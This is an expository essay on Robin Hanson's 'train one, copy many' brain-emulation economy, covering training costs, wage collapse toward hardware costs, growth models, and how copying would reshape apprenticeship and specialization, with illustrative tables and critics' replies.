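# Robin Hanson's "train one, copy many" workers and the comparison with mass production

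## What it means to train one worker and copy it many times

In *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy in which software copies of human minds do almost all the work. He calls such a copy an "em", short for brain emulation. To make one, engineers would scan a particular person's brain in fine detail, model how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the combined model on a computer. If the scan and the models were good enough, the em would respond to the world much as that person would, and could hold a conversation, learn a trade and do a job. Ems are hypothetical, but Hanson guesses that they could become cheap within about a century.

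An em is a computer file, so it is easy to copy. Hanson's website for the book describes the economic consequence: "Train an em to do some job and copy it a million times." Training an em lawyer costs the same as training a human lawyer, but it produces as many lawyers as there are computers to run them instead of just one.

Hanson uses "clan" for all the em copies descended from one original human, and "spur" for a short-lived copy that an em makes for a task of a few hours. A spur ends or retires when the task is done.

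### The assumptions behind the argument

The argument depends on ems being cheap to copy and behaving like the people they came from. Cheap copying makes it possible to have many ems, and faithful behaviour means every copy starts with the skills the original has learned.

The "train one, copy many" approach also depends on ems being hard to alter. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Andy Fitch, Hanson explained why they would be by comparing an em to old software moved to a new computer. A programmer can write an emulator, a program that makes the new machine behave like the old one, and the old software will run on it even if nobody understands how that software works. Engineers could run a brain in the same way while knowing little about how it is organized. In a talk also titled *The Age of Em*, Hanson described the result as a black box: people can turn it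 on or off, copy it, erase it or change its speed, but they can do very little else with it. They cannot extract its musical ability or merge two copies that have diverged.

Hanson assumes that engineers can neither write knowledge directly into an em nor merge copies. If they could, they would be able to make a lawyer without training one, or combine the experience of a thousand lawyers in a single em. Since they can't, somebody has to learn the job in the ordinary way, and copying the skill means copying the whole person.

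Hanson assumes competitive markets with little regulation, though he does not recommend such a world. In a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, he defended the assumption because economists predict best in that case and because it provides a reference point for judging any regulation. In the book, he accepts that strong global coordination could restrict copying, but thinks it would require surveillance that is hard to manage.

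Hanson also assumed in the book that other kinds of artificial intelligence would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. AI has since advanced much faster than that. The assumption affects whether an em economy ever comes about, but not the cost arithmetic of copying.

### How the idea developed

Hanson set out the core of the argument more than twenty years before the book, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), which uses the older word "upload" for an em and focuses mainly on population. Human numbers grow slowly because children take decades to raise. A copied upload doesn't need to be raised or taught a profession, so the upload population could grow as fast as factories built brains and bodies, provided someone paid the factories. He wrote that the economics of training could be "much like the current economics of software", with a large initial cost that sellers recover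 by charging more than each additional copy costs them.

Hanson returned to this idea in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, where he predicted that training a machine worker would eventually cost no more than a software update. Firms would train a few candidates intensely and copy the best.

By the 2012 talk, Hanson had reduced the idea to "you train one, and then you make millions of copies". He was talking about robots in general, meaning any factory-made machine that can replace people in most jobs and whose contents can be copied digitally. He narrowed the talk to emulations only later. The copying step therefore requires only a digital worker that can do the job. The claims about how ems would live, organize themselves and feel about being copied also require that worker to be a person.

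Hanson applies the same reasoning to childhood and to preparing for individual tasks. One em can plan a piece of work, then split into many copies who carry it out.

### What copying removes and what it leaves

Every human worker needs a separate childhood, schooling and job training. With ems, only one has to go through all of this, and its copies start from where it finished. Each copy still has running costs, because it needs its own computer hardware, energy and cooling for as long as it works.

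In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview he gave while writing the book, Hanson put the two costs together. The pay for a job would fall to the cost of hardware for one em, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to bring a second productive em into competition for the work. The last term concerns wages, which the next section takes up. The first two give the cost of supplying a year of skilled work:

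cost per worker-year = running cost + training cost / (number of copies × working years per copy)

Suppose training costs $1,000,000, running one copy costs $10,000 a year, and each copy works for ten years. These figures are illustrative and do not come from Hanson.

| Copies | Training cost per worker-year | Running cost per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $110,000 |
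| 10 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 1,000 | $100 | $10,000 | $10,100 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.10 | $10,000 | about $10,000 |

Most of the saving comes early. With ten copies, training is half of the total cost, and with a thousand it is one per cent. Beyond a thousand, extra copies barely lower the cost of each worker, and only cheaper hardware can reduce it much further. If the whole economy needed only three or four workers for a job, training would still be the larger part of what each one costs.

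The "year" in the formula has to be a year as the em experiences it. Hanson expects the hardware cost of running an em to rise in proportion to its speed, so a year of experienced work costs about the same at any speed, but a faster em finishes it sooner. At a thousand times human speed, which Hanson takes as typical, ten working years pass in under four days.

Spurs also reduce running costs. Hanson pointed out to io9 that a spur that works eight hours and then ends needs a third as much hardware time per hour of work as an em who works eight hours and rests for sixteen, because the em needs hardware even while resting. In the book he gives the saving as a factor of two or three, which fits the longer working days he expects of ems. However, whatever the spur learned on the job is lost when it ends.

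### The comparison with mass production

A car plant is expensive to design and equip, but each car then costs comparatively little to make. The more cars the plant makes, the smaller each car's share of the initial cost. Trained ems have the same cost structure, along with two other features of mass production.

Copying one trained worker many times produces a uniform workforce. Hanson suggested in 1994 that a large number of standardized workers might have an advantage in trades such as contract law, particularly in building a reputation, because a client who has dealt with one copy knows a good deal about the rest. He also thought that a large family of copies would think alike, which could hurt them in trades that depend on creativity.

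Copying workers also concentrates the supply of labour. In the 2012 talk, Hanson noted that a few suppliers dominate the market for most kinds of product today, whereas human families are spread far more evenly. If a handful of trained individuals can supply every worker that a job requires, a few suppliers dominate the labour market too. He expects about a thousand clans to earn most of the wages in the em economy.

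Hanson himself used the phrase "mass production". In the IEEE Spectrum article, he wrote that it could supply "intelligent, highly trained labor", the one input to production that had always been scarce. But the costs he gave there are for building machines: many billions of dollars for the first, perhaps millions for the first copy, and thousands or less for the millionth. These costs fall because emulation technology and hardware get cheaper, which is separate from the claim that one course of training can serve many workers. When he discusses training, he usually compares it with software.

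The chapter summaries that Hanson published with the book do not contain the phrase "mass production". They use the word "mass" in "mass-labor markets", which are markets for jobs that need very many copies of the same worker or team, as opposed to niche markets that need only a few. Factories appear in the discussion of economic growth. Readers who picture a skilled worker as an assembly-line product are therefore combining several of Hanson's points. The comparison is fair for costs, but software is a closer match for the training itself, because a factory has to build every car from raw materials, while a copied em arrives with its skills complete. Factories make the computers that ems run on.

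### Why factory-made workers would speed up growth

Hanson's argument about growth starts with the observation that today's economy can produce machines quickly but not skilled workers. Extra machines are of little use without people to operate them. In the 2012 talk, he gave the example of a worker with 500 machines who receives 500 more and becomes only slightly more productive. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. According to *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), Hanson's full account of the argument, these diminishing returns are why industrial economies have had to grow mostly by inventing better machines.

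In a standard textbook model, output is A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponents are based on the share of income that goes to wages in rich countries, which is about two thirds. Doubling capital alone raises output by 26 per cent, while doubling both capital and labour doubles output, and doubling both again doubles it again.

If factories make the workers too, labour becomes one more kind of capital. The model then reduces to output = A × K, which economists call an AK model. Hanson names it as the basis of his forecast in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. In this model, growth does not slow as capital accumulates, even if the workers become no more intelligent. The growth rate depends on how fast the stock of factories, machines and ems can reproduce itself, and on how much output people reinvest.

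Hanson estimates that an em economy would double in size every few weeks, compared with about every fifteen years for today's economy.

Hanson's historical argument starts from his estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 or 1,000 years under farming, and every fifteen years under industry. Each change of era raised the growth rate by a factor of between 60 and 250. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he concluded that another such jump would bring the doubling time down to between a week and a month. His own factors give a somewhat slower result, because fifteen years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 is three months. A larger problem is that the pattern rests on two transitions, and extrapolating from it would give the same number whether or not anyone ever built an em.

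Hanson's physical argument for fast growth rests on how long factories take to reproduce themselves, which he puts at a few weeks to a few months. This provides a mechanism that the historical pattern lacks. More recent estimates of the doubling time are much longer. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 analysis of an economy with fully automated labour, uses US data on what 398 sectors buy from one another and how much equipment each one needs. If labour were free and the economy reinvested all its output, it would double in about 1.1 years at current rates of plant use, or in six months if every plant ran every hour of the week. Including robots, computers, costlier resources and construction delays gives a range of roughly nine months to 1.2 years. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* gives a similar figure of about one year with current physical technology, and reaches days or weeks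 only by assuming nanotechnology.

The estimates probably differ because the methods count different things. A machine-tool plant may produce its own weight in machine tools within a month, but it also needs steel, electricity and a building, and the mines and power stations behind those take longer to reproduce. The difference is large, since an economy that doubles monthly grows about 4,000-fold in a year. These calculations are consistent with Hanson's mechanism, and even annual doubling would be far faster than historical growth. But to double in the few weeks he suggests, an economy would need much better production methods as well as copied workers.

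The economist Bryan Caplan, who reviewed Hanson's claims at Econlib (2016), rejects even annual doubling because he sees too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. The 2026 analysis measures bottlenecks such as construction delays and scarce minerals, which slow growth without stopping it. Political and social resistance is harder to model, and Hanson largely sets it aside by assuming light regulation.

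### Where a worker differs from a factory product

Copies of an em are identical only at the moment of copying, whereas cars of the same model stay much the same after they leave the plant. Each copy then has its own experiences and learns different things, so a clan becomes less standardized the longer its members work. These differences can be useful to an employer, but no one can combine what the members have learned, because ems cannot merge.

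Ems also age. Hanson expects a mind to become less flexible as it adapts to particular circumstances, until after one or a few subjective centuries it can no longer compete with younger ems and has to retire. By contrast, an owner of ordinary software can keep running the same version indefinitely. In the 1994 essay, Hanson recognized that, because of ageing, it might only be worth investing in training backup copies saved before the mind passed some critical age.

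In Hanson's account, the number of copies depends on the original's consent as well as on demand for the work. He imagined a contract lawyer, already an upload, who receives an offer from someone willing to pay for a copy of her. She might accept if she thought the copy would find its life worth living, which would depend on whether its wages and any starting wealth covered a minimum standard of living. The copy might even begin in debt for its own brain and body. If she refused, someone could still steal a copy. Hanson expected uploads to be somewhat paranoid about security, since a single stolen copy could become millions of enslaved ones.

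An em who works as a contract lawyer has to consider, before agreeing to be copied, that the copy would compete with her for the same clients. The copy would have exactly her skills and could make further copies of itself. A manufacturer does not compete with its products for work in this way. Hanson suggested that some families of copies would respond by deciding centrally how many copies to make, with individual members giving up the freedom to copy themselves.

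## Why copying would push wages down to the cost of hardware

The formula gives the cost of supplying a trained em. Wages fall to that cost only if ems compete until nobody can charge more. Hanson argues that they would, starting with the example of a contract lawyer in his 1994 essay.

### How a few willing workers set the wage for a trade

The lawyer has some minimum income at which she would agree to be copied. Hanson pointed out that if she accepts one copy on those terms, she has the same reason to accept the next. She keeps making copies until the growing number of lawyers pushes the wage down to her minimum.

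Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, running an em costs $10,000, and three of the lawyers are ems. The first would agree to be copied at any wage above $60,000, the second above $30,000 and the third above $12,000. As copies push the wage down, the first two soon stop copying, but the third continues until pay in the whole trade is close to $12,000. The trade then employs more lawyers than before, most of them copies of her, and the others must accept her wage or leave.

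The wage therefore depends on the least demanding em who can do the job well, not on what the typical lawyer wants. Besides the cheap copying and light regulation that Hanson assumes throughout, this requires at least a few capable ems who will accept low wages and cannot agree among themselves to keep wages up. If no em has been trained in a trade, wages take longer to fall, because somebody has to lend an em the money to learn it.

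In the book, Hanson estimates that once 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful "tweaks", or small adjustments to a mind, almost all wages would fall to no more than about four times running cost. In the example, that means $40,000 or less. So few people are enough because a job needs only two or three good candidates who will undercut one another.

Hanson calls such wages "Malthusian", after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output.

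### Why talent stops earning a premium

A gifted lawyer earns more today because few people are as good and she can only work so many hours. Copying her would remove that scarcity. In a passage of the book that Caplan quotes at Econlib, Hanson argues that most of the extra pay for being smarter, healthier or prettier would disappear, because the most skilled ems could be as plentiful as any others. Pay would still vary with the cost of training, since nobody would fund ten years of study for a job that paid the same as one that takes a week to learn.

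The mix of jobs would also change. Employers hire fewer lawyers relative to janitors partly because lawyers cost more. If an em lawyer cost little more than an em janitor, employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

The best ems would keep a small wage premium, which Hanson estimated in *Boost For Being Best*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He assumed that ability follows a normal distribution among ten billion people and used today's spread of wages to convert ability into productivity. The best person at a task is then four to five times as productive as the median person, but only about three per cent more productive than the second best. Today the best person can fill only one post, so most employers must settle for someone much less able. An employer of ems can always hire a copy of the second best, so the best clan can charge extra only for its three per cent advantage.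 Hanson calculated that this premium would give each worker about 20 minutes of extra leisure a day, and thought the true figure was probably somewhat higher.

Hanson also expects wages to make up a larger share of world income even as each wage falls. If pay falls tenfold while the number of workers grows a thousandfold, total wages grow a hundredfold. Their share rises only if they also grow faster than other income. The 1994 essay suggests this could happen because employers use more workers, and give each fewer tools, when labour gets cheaper. The ems would pay much of their wages to the suppliers of their hardware, energy and cooling.

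### A growth model with machine workers

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, turned the wage argument into a model that covers any machine able to replace human workers, with uploads as one example. Output depends on four things:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

This equation adds M, ordinary computers, to the textbook model behind Hanson's growth argument. Y is output, and K now covers all other capital, including education. The exponents show how strongly each input affects output. If α, the exponent on labour, is 0.25, one per cent more labour raises output by about 0.25 per cent.

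In Hanson's model, labour is the sum of human workers and machine workers, L = H + U, so a machine worker can take a human's place. Ordinary computers enter the model separately and make workers more productive. Hanson uses this distinction to explain how machines could raise wages for a long time and later lower them.

Investors buy a machine worker only if its earnings cover the interest on its price and the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper. If computer prices halve every two years, the loss is about 35 per cent a year. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, a new $10,000 machine would have to earn about $4,500 a year. While human wages are below that level, nobody builds machine workers, and wages rise with output per person. Once wages reach that level, investors add machine workers as long as they earn more than they cost. From then on, wages follow the price of computers and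 halve every two years. Human wages fall too, because humans sell the same labour.

Hanson's example uses α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02. The human population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, technology improves by one per cent, and computer prices halve every two years. Growth without machine workers is then:

(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.35) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3 per cent a year

When machine workers arrive, labour's exponent of 0.25 no longer applies to the slowly growing human population. It joins the exponent on computers, whose price is falling quickly:

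(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45 per cent a year

| | Growth per year | Output doubles in | Human wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | 4.3% | 16 years | rise with output per person |
| Machine workers in all jobs | 45% | 18 months | fall with computer prices |
| Some jobs stay human | 31% | 27 months | rise with output per person |

The last row covers the possibility that customers insist on humans for some services, perhaps for status. Hanson gives those jobs an exponent of 0.05. The 31 per cent follows from his formula. Human wages would then grow by almost 30 per cent a year, but at any given level of output per person they would be a fifth of what they were when humans did all the work. Wages would need about five years of such growth to recover.

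In a more gradual version of the model, machines take over jobs one type at a time, starting with those where humans have the smallest advantage. Human wages can keep rising until machines do most of the work. The shift could still be fast, with machines going from a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years under one set of assumptions.

Hanson's model leaves out the saving from copying a trained worker. Even where he separates software from hardware, he treats software as capital that costs as much per unit as other capital. In the model, wages fall because machine workers are good substitutes for humans and keep getting cheaper. Copying matters because it could make such substitutes available in skilled trades. Hanson also assumes that factories can produce machine workers instantly. To show that growth as fast as the model's was not absurd, he cited a highly uncertain projection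 from historical trends that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, which did not happen.

### Whether innovation could keep wages up

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, though he thinks wages could take longer to fall. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace human workers in every task. Adding a huge number of AGI workers to a fixed stock of factories and roads would lower the value of each extra worker, and therefore wages. But AGIs would also build factories and make discoveries, which would raise wages. Barnett thinks this second effect could outweigh the first for many years.

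In the long run Hanson expects wages to fall, because innovation has physical limits. Productivity growth of one per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Land and energy are also limited, and investment cannot create more of them. As more workers share them, each additional worker adds less output.

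Wages fall sooner in Hanson's model because investors can always buy more machine workers at the going price. If an invention makes workers more productive, investors add workers until the wage falls back to the cost of a machine. Barnett's model leaves out this response, so wages in it can keep rising with technology. Which of them is right about the first decades depends largely on how fast chip factories and power stations can expand.

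Both expect the lower limit on wages to be the cost of a machine's upkeep. When all workers are human, wages cannot stay below what a person needs to live, because the workforce would shrink. If an AGI needs less energy than a person to do the same work, that limit disappears. Some economists reply that humans would always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task for which they give up less other work than a machine would. Barnett agrees that humans could find work, but points out that the theory doesn't guarantee they would earn enough to buy food. He guesses there is a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

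### Who pays for the training

If identical copies bid wages down to running cost, nobody recovers the cost of training them. In the earlier example with 1,000 copies, the wage must be $10,100 a year to cover all costs. But once the training is over, a copy with no other work would gain by accepting $10,001. Anyone who expected the copies to undercut one another in this way would not have paid the $1,000,000 to train them.

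The remedies in Hanson's 1994 essay were the software seller's mark-up and central control over how many copies a family makes. In a discussion with readers at Overcoming Bias, he added that a clan would pay for training and marketing in return for a fraction of its members' wages. A member could make a copy to take a new job only if the job paid enough to cover that fraction.

One reader doubted such a contract would hold, because a copy facing deletion would accept any wage that kept it running. A single defector who could be copied freely would then eliminate the clan's margin. Hanson replied that clans without such contracts would go bankrupt, leaving only those that had them. This explains why surviving clans would want to enforce their contracts, but it doesn't show that they could. If enforcement failed, firms would train fewer ems.

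The danger is greater in small trades, where training is a larger part of the cost. A defector from a trade with ten copies could offer the same work at half the price, but an employer would gain little by hiring a defector from a trade with a million.

Rival clans can also undercut one another, which is why the wage formula Hanson gave io9 includes the cost of bringing a second productive em into competition. A clan will not pay to enter a trade if it expects the wage to fall to running cost as soon as it enters. Hanson forecasts that about 1,000 clans would earn most wages, which would make training costs easier to recover because each clan could spread them over many copies and would face only a few serious rivals. He also expects the leading clans to discriminate against less common ones.

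Mind theft would make it harder for a clan to recover what it spent on training, because someone who steals a trained em pays only for hardware and can undercut the clan. In the 2012 talk, Hanson also described similar but legal competition from "open source" ems, who let anyone copy them and will do almost any job for the cost of their hardware. Other ems could then charge more only to the extent that they were better. If an open-source lawyer costs $10,000 a year, a lawyer who gets 20 per cent more done can charge up to about $12,000. A clan whose training made its ems no better than the open-source ones would recover none of its training costs.

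### Unwilling workers, cartels and minimum wages

Hanson accepted in 1994 that few people who would make productive ems would now agree to work at subsistence wages, but he argued that those who did agree would multiply. After many rounds of copying, most ems would descend from people who value life even when it is hard. Investors would speed this up by lending to such people first, because they would be the most likely to repay. But these people would also have to be very good at the job. A trade with only one such em could stay well paid, which is a reason to take the figure of 1,000 scans seriously.

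Ems might instead form a cartel. A clan could limit its own numbers, but it could not keep wages up across a whole trade unless rival clans did the same. In the draft for the paperback, Hanson considered what would happen if the best two clans coordinated fully while still competing with the third. The best clan's extra leisure would rise from 20 minutes a day to 30, and the second clan's from nothing to 10. Each would gain only 10 minutes because the third clan is nearly as good. In another post at Overcoming Bias, he argued that firms and cities would avoid depending too heavily on any one clan because they would fear nepotism.

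Hanson told io9 that a legal minimum wage could raise wages, but that it would put a jurisdiction at a disadvantage and tempt businesspeople to run hidden copies of themselves, so enforcement might have to be draconian. In 1994 he preferred taxing uploads and their copies and giving the money to people who would otherwise lose out. He noted that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

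### Whether ems would be free workers

Caplan accepts much of the wage argument. He thinks the Malthusian model has been a colossal failure for biological humans over the past few centuries but would apply to minds that can be copied. He disagrees with Hanson partly about how those minds would live. In his review at Econlib, he argued that firms would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who never complain, and could use threats of pain or death to make them work.

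Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias) that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical labour. He argued that ems would resemble the few hundred most productive people alive today, who are not motivated by fear of pain. Caplan objected in a rejoinder at Econlib that research on motivation mostly studies workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they produced a bomb quickly. Hanson added in *Caplan Debate Status*, on the same blog as his first reply, that the first scans would destroy the brain, so unless somebody killed people to scan them, the first people scanned would have to be volunteers who expected decent treatment.

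One team of scientists is weak evidence for a whole economy, and Hanson's comparison with today's top performers assumes that ems would have similar freedom. The disagreement matters a great deal for the ems but less for the price of labour. Hanson told io9 that supply and demand set that price whether ems are slaves or citizens, and that slavery offers little profit when wages are already near subsistence. If anything, coercion would make cheap labour more likely, because nobody would need to find willing workers.

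Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, worried that an employer who controlled the reward centres of an em's brain could make it want nothing except its work, which he considered worse than slavery. Such an em would not insist on any minimum wage.

### Humans who own capital and humans who do not

Caplan's other complaint is that Hanson makes the future sound bleak for humans when it would make them rich, since they start out owning everything the em economy grows from. Caplan asked whether anyone should feel sorry for General Motors' majority shareholders because they don't personally assemble cars. Hanson agreed that humans could own most of the em world for a while, and said he had called them "marginalized" to acknowledge the concerns of people who dislike humans no longer being at the centre of events.

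How long humans would keep this wealth is less certain. Caplan calculated at Econlib that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance per human year would be about 40 per cent. His figure assumes about 100 em generations per human year. At the speed Hanson considers typical, a human year contains 1,000 em years, or 40 generations of 25 years, and the chance is about 18 per cent. Hanson did not dispute the calculation, but replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" that ems would respect human property because they relied on the same laws and financial system.

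In an earlier Econlib post, Caplan explained that humans would consume far more than machines because they would own land, capital and robots as well as their own labour. His slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist optimistic about population growth. A ThinkProgress writer replied in *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* that the division would instead be plenty for capital and subsistence for labour. A human who owned nothing would be in the same position as the robots, but with higher living costs.

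Hanson told io9 that most humans would need assets such as shares, bonds, real estate or patents to survive. Those without any might receive charity, possibly as a chance to become an em. In 1994 he claimed that most people could gain from the change, but he assumed that they held similar mixes of assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads. People whose main asset is their ability to work do not hold such a mix. He suggested that they could sell part of their future wages in exchange for shares in investment funds, but they would have to do so before buyers expected those wages to collapse.

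## What happens to training, apprenticeship and specialization

In the examples so far, training has been a fixed sum of $1,000,000 spent on one em. A clan that can spread the cost over a million workers could afford to spend far more. It could also train many ems for a job even though it needs only one of them to turn out well.

### Training many and copying the best

Under Hanson's plan of training a few candidates intensely and copying the best, a medical school for ems would need only one outstanding graduate. A human medical school could not follow this plan, because each of its students will treat patients and so nearly all of them have to be competent.

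Training one worker and copying it many times helps explain why Hanson claims, in his chapter summaries, that ems want productivity to vary little among workers but a great deal among trainees. Poor work harms everyone who relies on it, but trainees who do badly are simply not copied.

If trainees' results are normally distributed, the best of 10 averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. The illustrative table below shows when extra trainees are worth their cost. It uses the earlier figures of $1,000,000 to train each em, $10,000 a year to run a copy and ten working years, and assumes that one standard deviation equals 10 per cent of an average trainee's output. The last two columns give the cost of producing what an average trainee would produce in a year.

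| Trainees | Output of the best one | Cost with 1,000 copies | Cost with 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $10,100 | $10,000 |
| 10 | 115% | $9,500 | $8,700 |
| 100 | 125% | $16,000 | $8,000 |
| 1,000 | 132% | $83,000 | $7,600 |

It is worth training about ten candidates for a trade with a thousand jobs, and worth spending a billion dollars to train a thousand candidates for a trade with a million jobs. That billion dollars adds only $100 a year to the cost of each worker.

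Variety among trainees is valuable for the same reason. Suppose a teaching method lowers the average result by 5 per cent but doubles the spread. A school with one student should avoid it, but a clan with a thousand trainees should adopt it because its best trainee would then produce about 160 per cent of the old average instead of 132.

This assumes that the clan can tell which trainee is best. If test scores correlate at only 0.5 with job performance, the top scorer's job performance averages 1.6 standard deviations above the mean in a group of a thousand, half the gain in the table. A trial at work would be a better test. At a thousand times human speed, a year's trial takes less than nine hours, unless the job depends on people or machines that run more slowly.

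### From childhood to retirement

An em who becomes a contract lawyer may well have been scanned as a child. Hanson expects employers to scan people at the peak of their careers first, and later to prefer young people, who can learn the new economy's jobs more easily. In the questions after his talk *The Age of Em*, he said employers would be looking for five-year-olds to scan. Because the early scans destroy the brain, he predicted conflict with people who object.

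In the 2012 talk, Hanson explained that the em economy would have few children of its own, because an employer who needs a new kind of worker might as well copy an adult and retrain it. Those children would be rather like celebrities, because many later copies would know the details of their lives. He also expects clans to pay for young ems to do impressive things that older copies can brag about.

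At a thousand times human speed, the lawyer would finish twenty years of schooling and practice in about a week. She then starts work, and her clan makes most of its copies when she is near her most productive age. Hanson puts that age at a subjective 50 or more for most ems, though it depends on the job. According to a passage of the book quoted on Slate Star Codex, novelists who work by experiment tend to do their best work between about 38 and 50, and "conceptual" novelists between 29 and 40.

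The lawyer would know a lot about her future because older copies of her would already have lived through it. Hanson said she could see which city she would live in and whom she would marry, and that the marriage would work. Her clan might also coach her through a voice in her head, using statistics from similar copies. The advice would be less useful if her team had developed its own way of doing things.

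An em's useful career might last a subjective century, which would take about five weeks of calendar time at typical em speed. Hanson compares the mental decline that ends it to the human shift from fluid intelligence (the ability to learn new things) to crystallized intelligence (accumulated knowledge). A slightly younger copy, trained in slightly newer methods, then takes over. The older lawyer can retire at one per cent of her working speed for one per cent of the cost.

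Apprenticeship therefore survives, but apprentices are rare. Suppose a thousand trainees each spend twenty years preparing for a job, and a total of a million copies then each do it for ten years. That is one year of training for every 500 years of work, compared with one for every two for a human who trains for twenty years and works for forty.

### Whether ems would really grow inflexible

Hanson bases his prediction of mental decline on an analogy with software, which becomes harder to change as programmers keep adapting it. Some of his readers thought the analogy was poor. In *Can you think of exceptions?*, a discussion at Overcoming Bias, one argued that old minds decline because their cells age, as muscle and liver cells do. The reader added that artificial neural networks can learn new tasks without decaying in this way. Hanson replied that these networks still have an architecture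 that could become fragile, and that cell ageing might not explain all human decline.

In another exchange at Overcoming Bias, a reader suggested that what a brain learns is more like a program's data than its code, and that data can keep changing forever. Hanson answered that code decays even when the hardware works perfectly. He is right about code, but that doesn't show that brains are like code. It is hard to settle the question with human evidence, because every old mind so far has also had old cells. If the readers are right, engineers could leave ageing out of the emulation. A trained em would then stay useful until its job changed, and clans would need even fewer apprentices.

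### Why most ems would forget most of their work

An em becomes skilled partly by remembering what happened at work, but Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work in the em economy because the two- or threefold saving in running costs usually outweighs the lost learning.

According to research Hanson cites in the book, mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute, and rest restores it at about one per cent a minute. After an hour, a worker is about 6 per cent less effective and needs six minutes to recover. Many spur tasks would therefore last about an hour.

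Scott Alexander, at Slate Star Codex, gave the example of an emulated surgeon whose employer saves a copy of it when it is well rested. When the surgeon gets tired, the employer lets it finish its operation, deletes it and starts the saved copy on the next one. This removes the need for more sleep, but the surgeon also doesn't learn from its operations.

In the 2012 talk, Hanson gave the example of a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day. Each morning the plumber splits into a thousand copies, and each copy does a two-hour job. All but one then end, and the survivor has the rest of the day off. Together the copies do 2,000 hours of work, while the survivor has about 14 waking hours of leisure, so across all copies the plumber spends more than 99 per cent of its waking time working.

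After twenty years of this, the plumber would remember about 7,300 jobs out of 7.3 million. That is probably enough practice for ordinary repairs. But a fault that turns up once in 100,000 jobs would have occurred about 73 times, and the surviving plumber would have only a 7 per cent chance of remembering any of them. The clan could reduce the loss by keeping the copy that had the most instructive day, or by having the spurs write reports, though a report can't pass on everything a plumber learns by doing the job.

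Software development suffers less from this problem. In another of Hanson's examples, a developer designs the main parts of a program and how they connect, then splits into copies who each take one part. Those copies divide their parts and split again. Once a part works, most of the copies that wrote it end, and one remains to test the larger system. Eventually a single developer is left with a finished program and doesn't remember writing most of the code, but the code survives. Hanson thinks this would allow larger and more coherent designs, because the same mind that had the idea would also work out the details.

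Hanson also sees an advantage in forgetting. If experience gradually makes a mind inflexible, each task an em remembers shortens the rest of its career. He said that an em would probably choose not to remember a task if it could do the task nearly as well that way.

Spurs don't suit every job. When a reader at Econlib asked why anyone would keep an em chef running after it had produced a recipe, Hanson replied that in many jobs workers learn useful things about customers, tools and suppliers over time. An employer has to weigh the savings from using a spur against the value of those lessons.

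### How narrow a job can become

In the 2012 talk, Hanson predicted more specialization and more niches in any bigger, richer economy. A narrow skill is worth learning only if there is enough demand for it, and a larger market has more demand for everything. He also expects em firms to have more specific job roles than firms today.

Copying makes some of this specialization very cheap. If a trade employs a million copies and trains ten candidates, training adds $1 a year to the $10,000 cost of running each copy. If the trade splits into 100 narrower jobs, each with 10,000 copies and ten trained candidates, training adds $100 a year per copy. The split is worthwhile if specialists get just over one per cent more done.

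With only ten copies in each job, the same split becomes expensive. Even one trainee per job would add $10,000 a year to the cost of each worker, so a specialist would have to do twice as much as a generalist. Short-lived jobs have the same problem, because each copy has fewer working years to spread the cost over. This fits Hanson's expectation that smarter ems would specialize more in stable jobs and less in others.

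A clan can afford narrow training and a large group of trainees in a mass labour market, but in a niche market it may have to copy an em trained for a related job and accept that the em will be slower at first.

### Why whole teams are copied together

Copying workers one at a time would cause social problems. In the 2012 talk, Hanson asked which copy of a friend an em should invite to a party if the two have different numbers of copies. An em might also confide in a copy of a colleague that ends that evening, and find the next day that the colleague remembers nothing of the conversation.

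Hanson's solution is to copy the whole team, which might have a hundred or a thousand members. Friends and lovers stay together, and the team ends or retires together. He thinks several copies of one person on the same team would feel strange, so members would mostly come from different clans. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, describes employers assembling teams from several clans and copying the most successful teams as often as needed. Employers can then choose the best team the same way they choose the best trainee.

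Hanson expects teams in mass labour markets to almost never break up and to socialize mostly among themselves. Ems in niche markets would coordinate less on when they start and retire, because there is less demand for identical teams. Their working lives would be more like those of people today, with colleagues who come and go.

Copying teams may also help with a difficulty that Hanson raised in 1994. He accepted that in most jobs, people learn mainly by watching and working with their co-workers. A fast upload could read the books quickly, but it could learn from its co-workers only at their speed. At first most co-workers would be human, so extra speed might not be worth its cost. He thought the problem would ease as uploads formed communities that ran at the same higher speed.

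A copied team keeps what its members have learned about one another, such as who checks the figures and who can calm an angry client. If an employer copied only one member, much of that knowledge would be useless. But each copy of the team still has to get to know its new employer's customers and suppliers.

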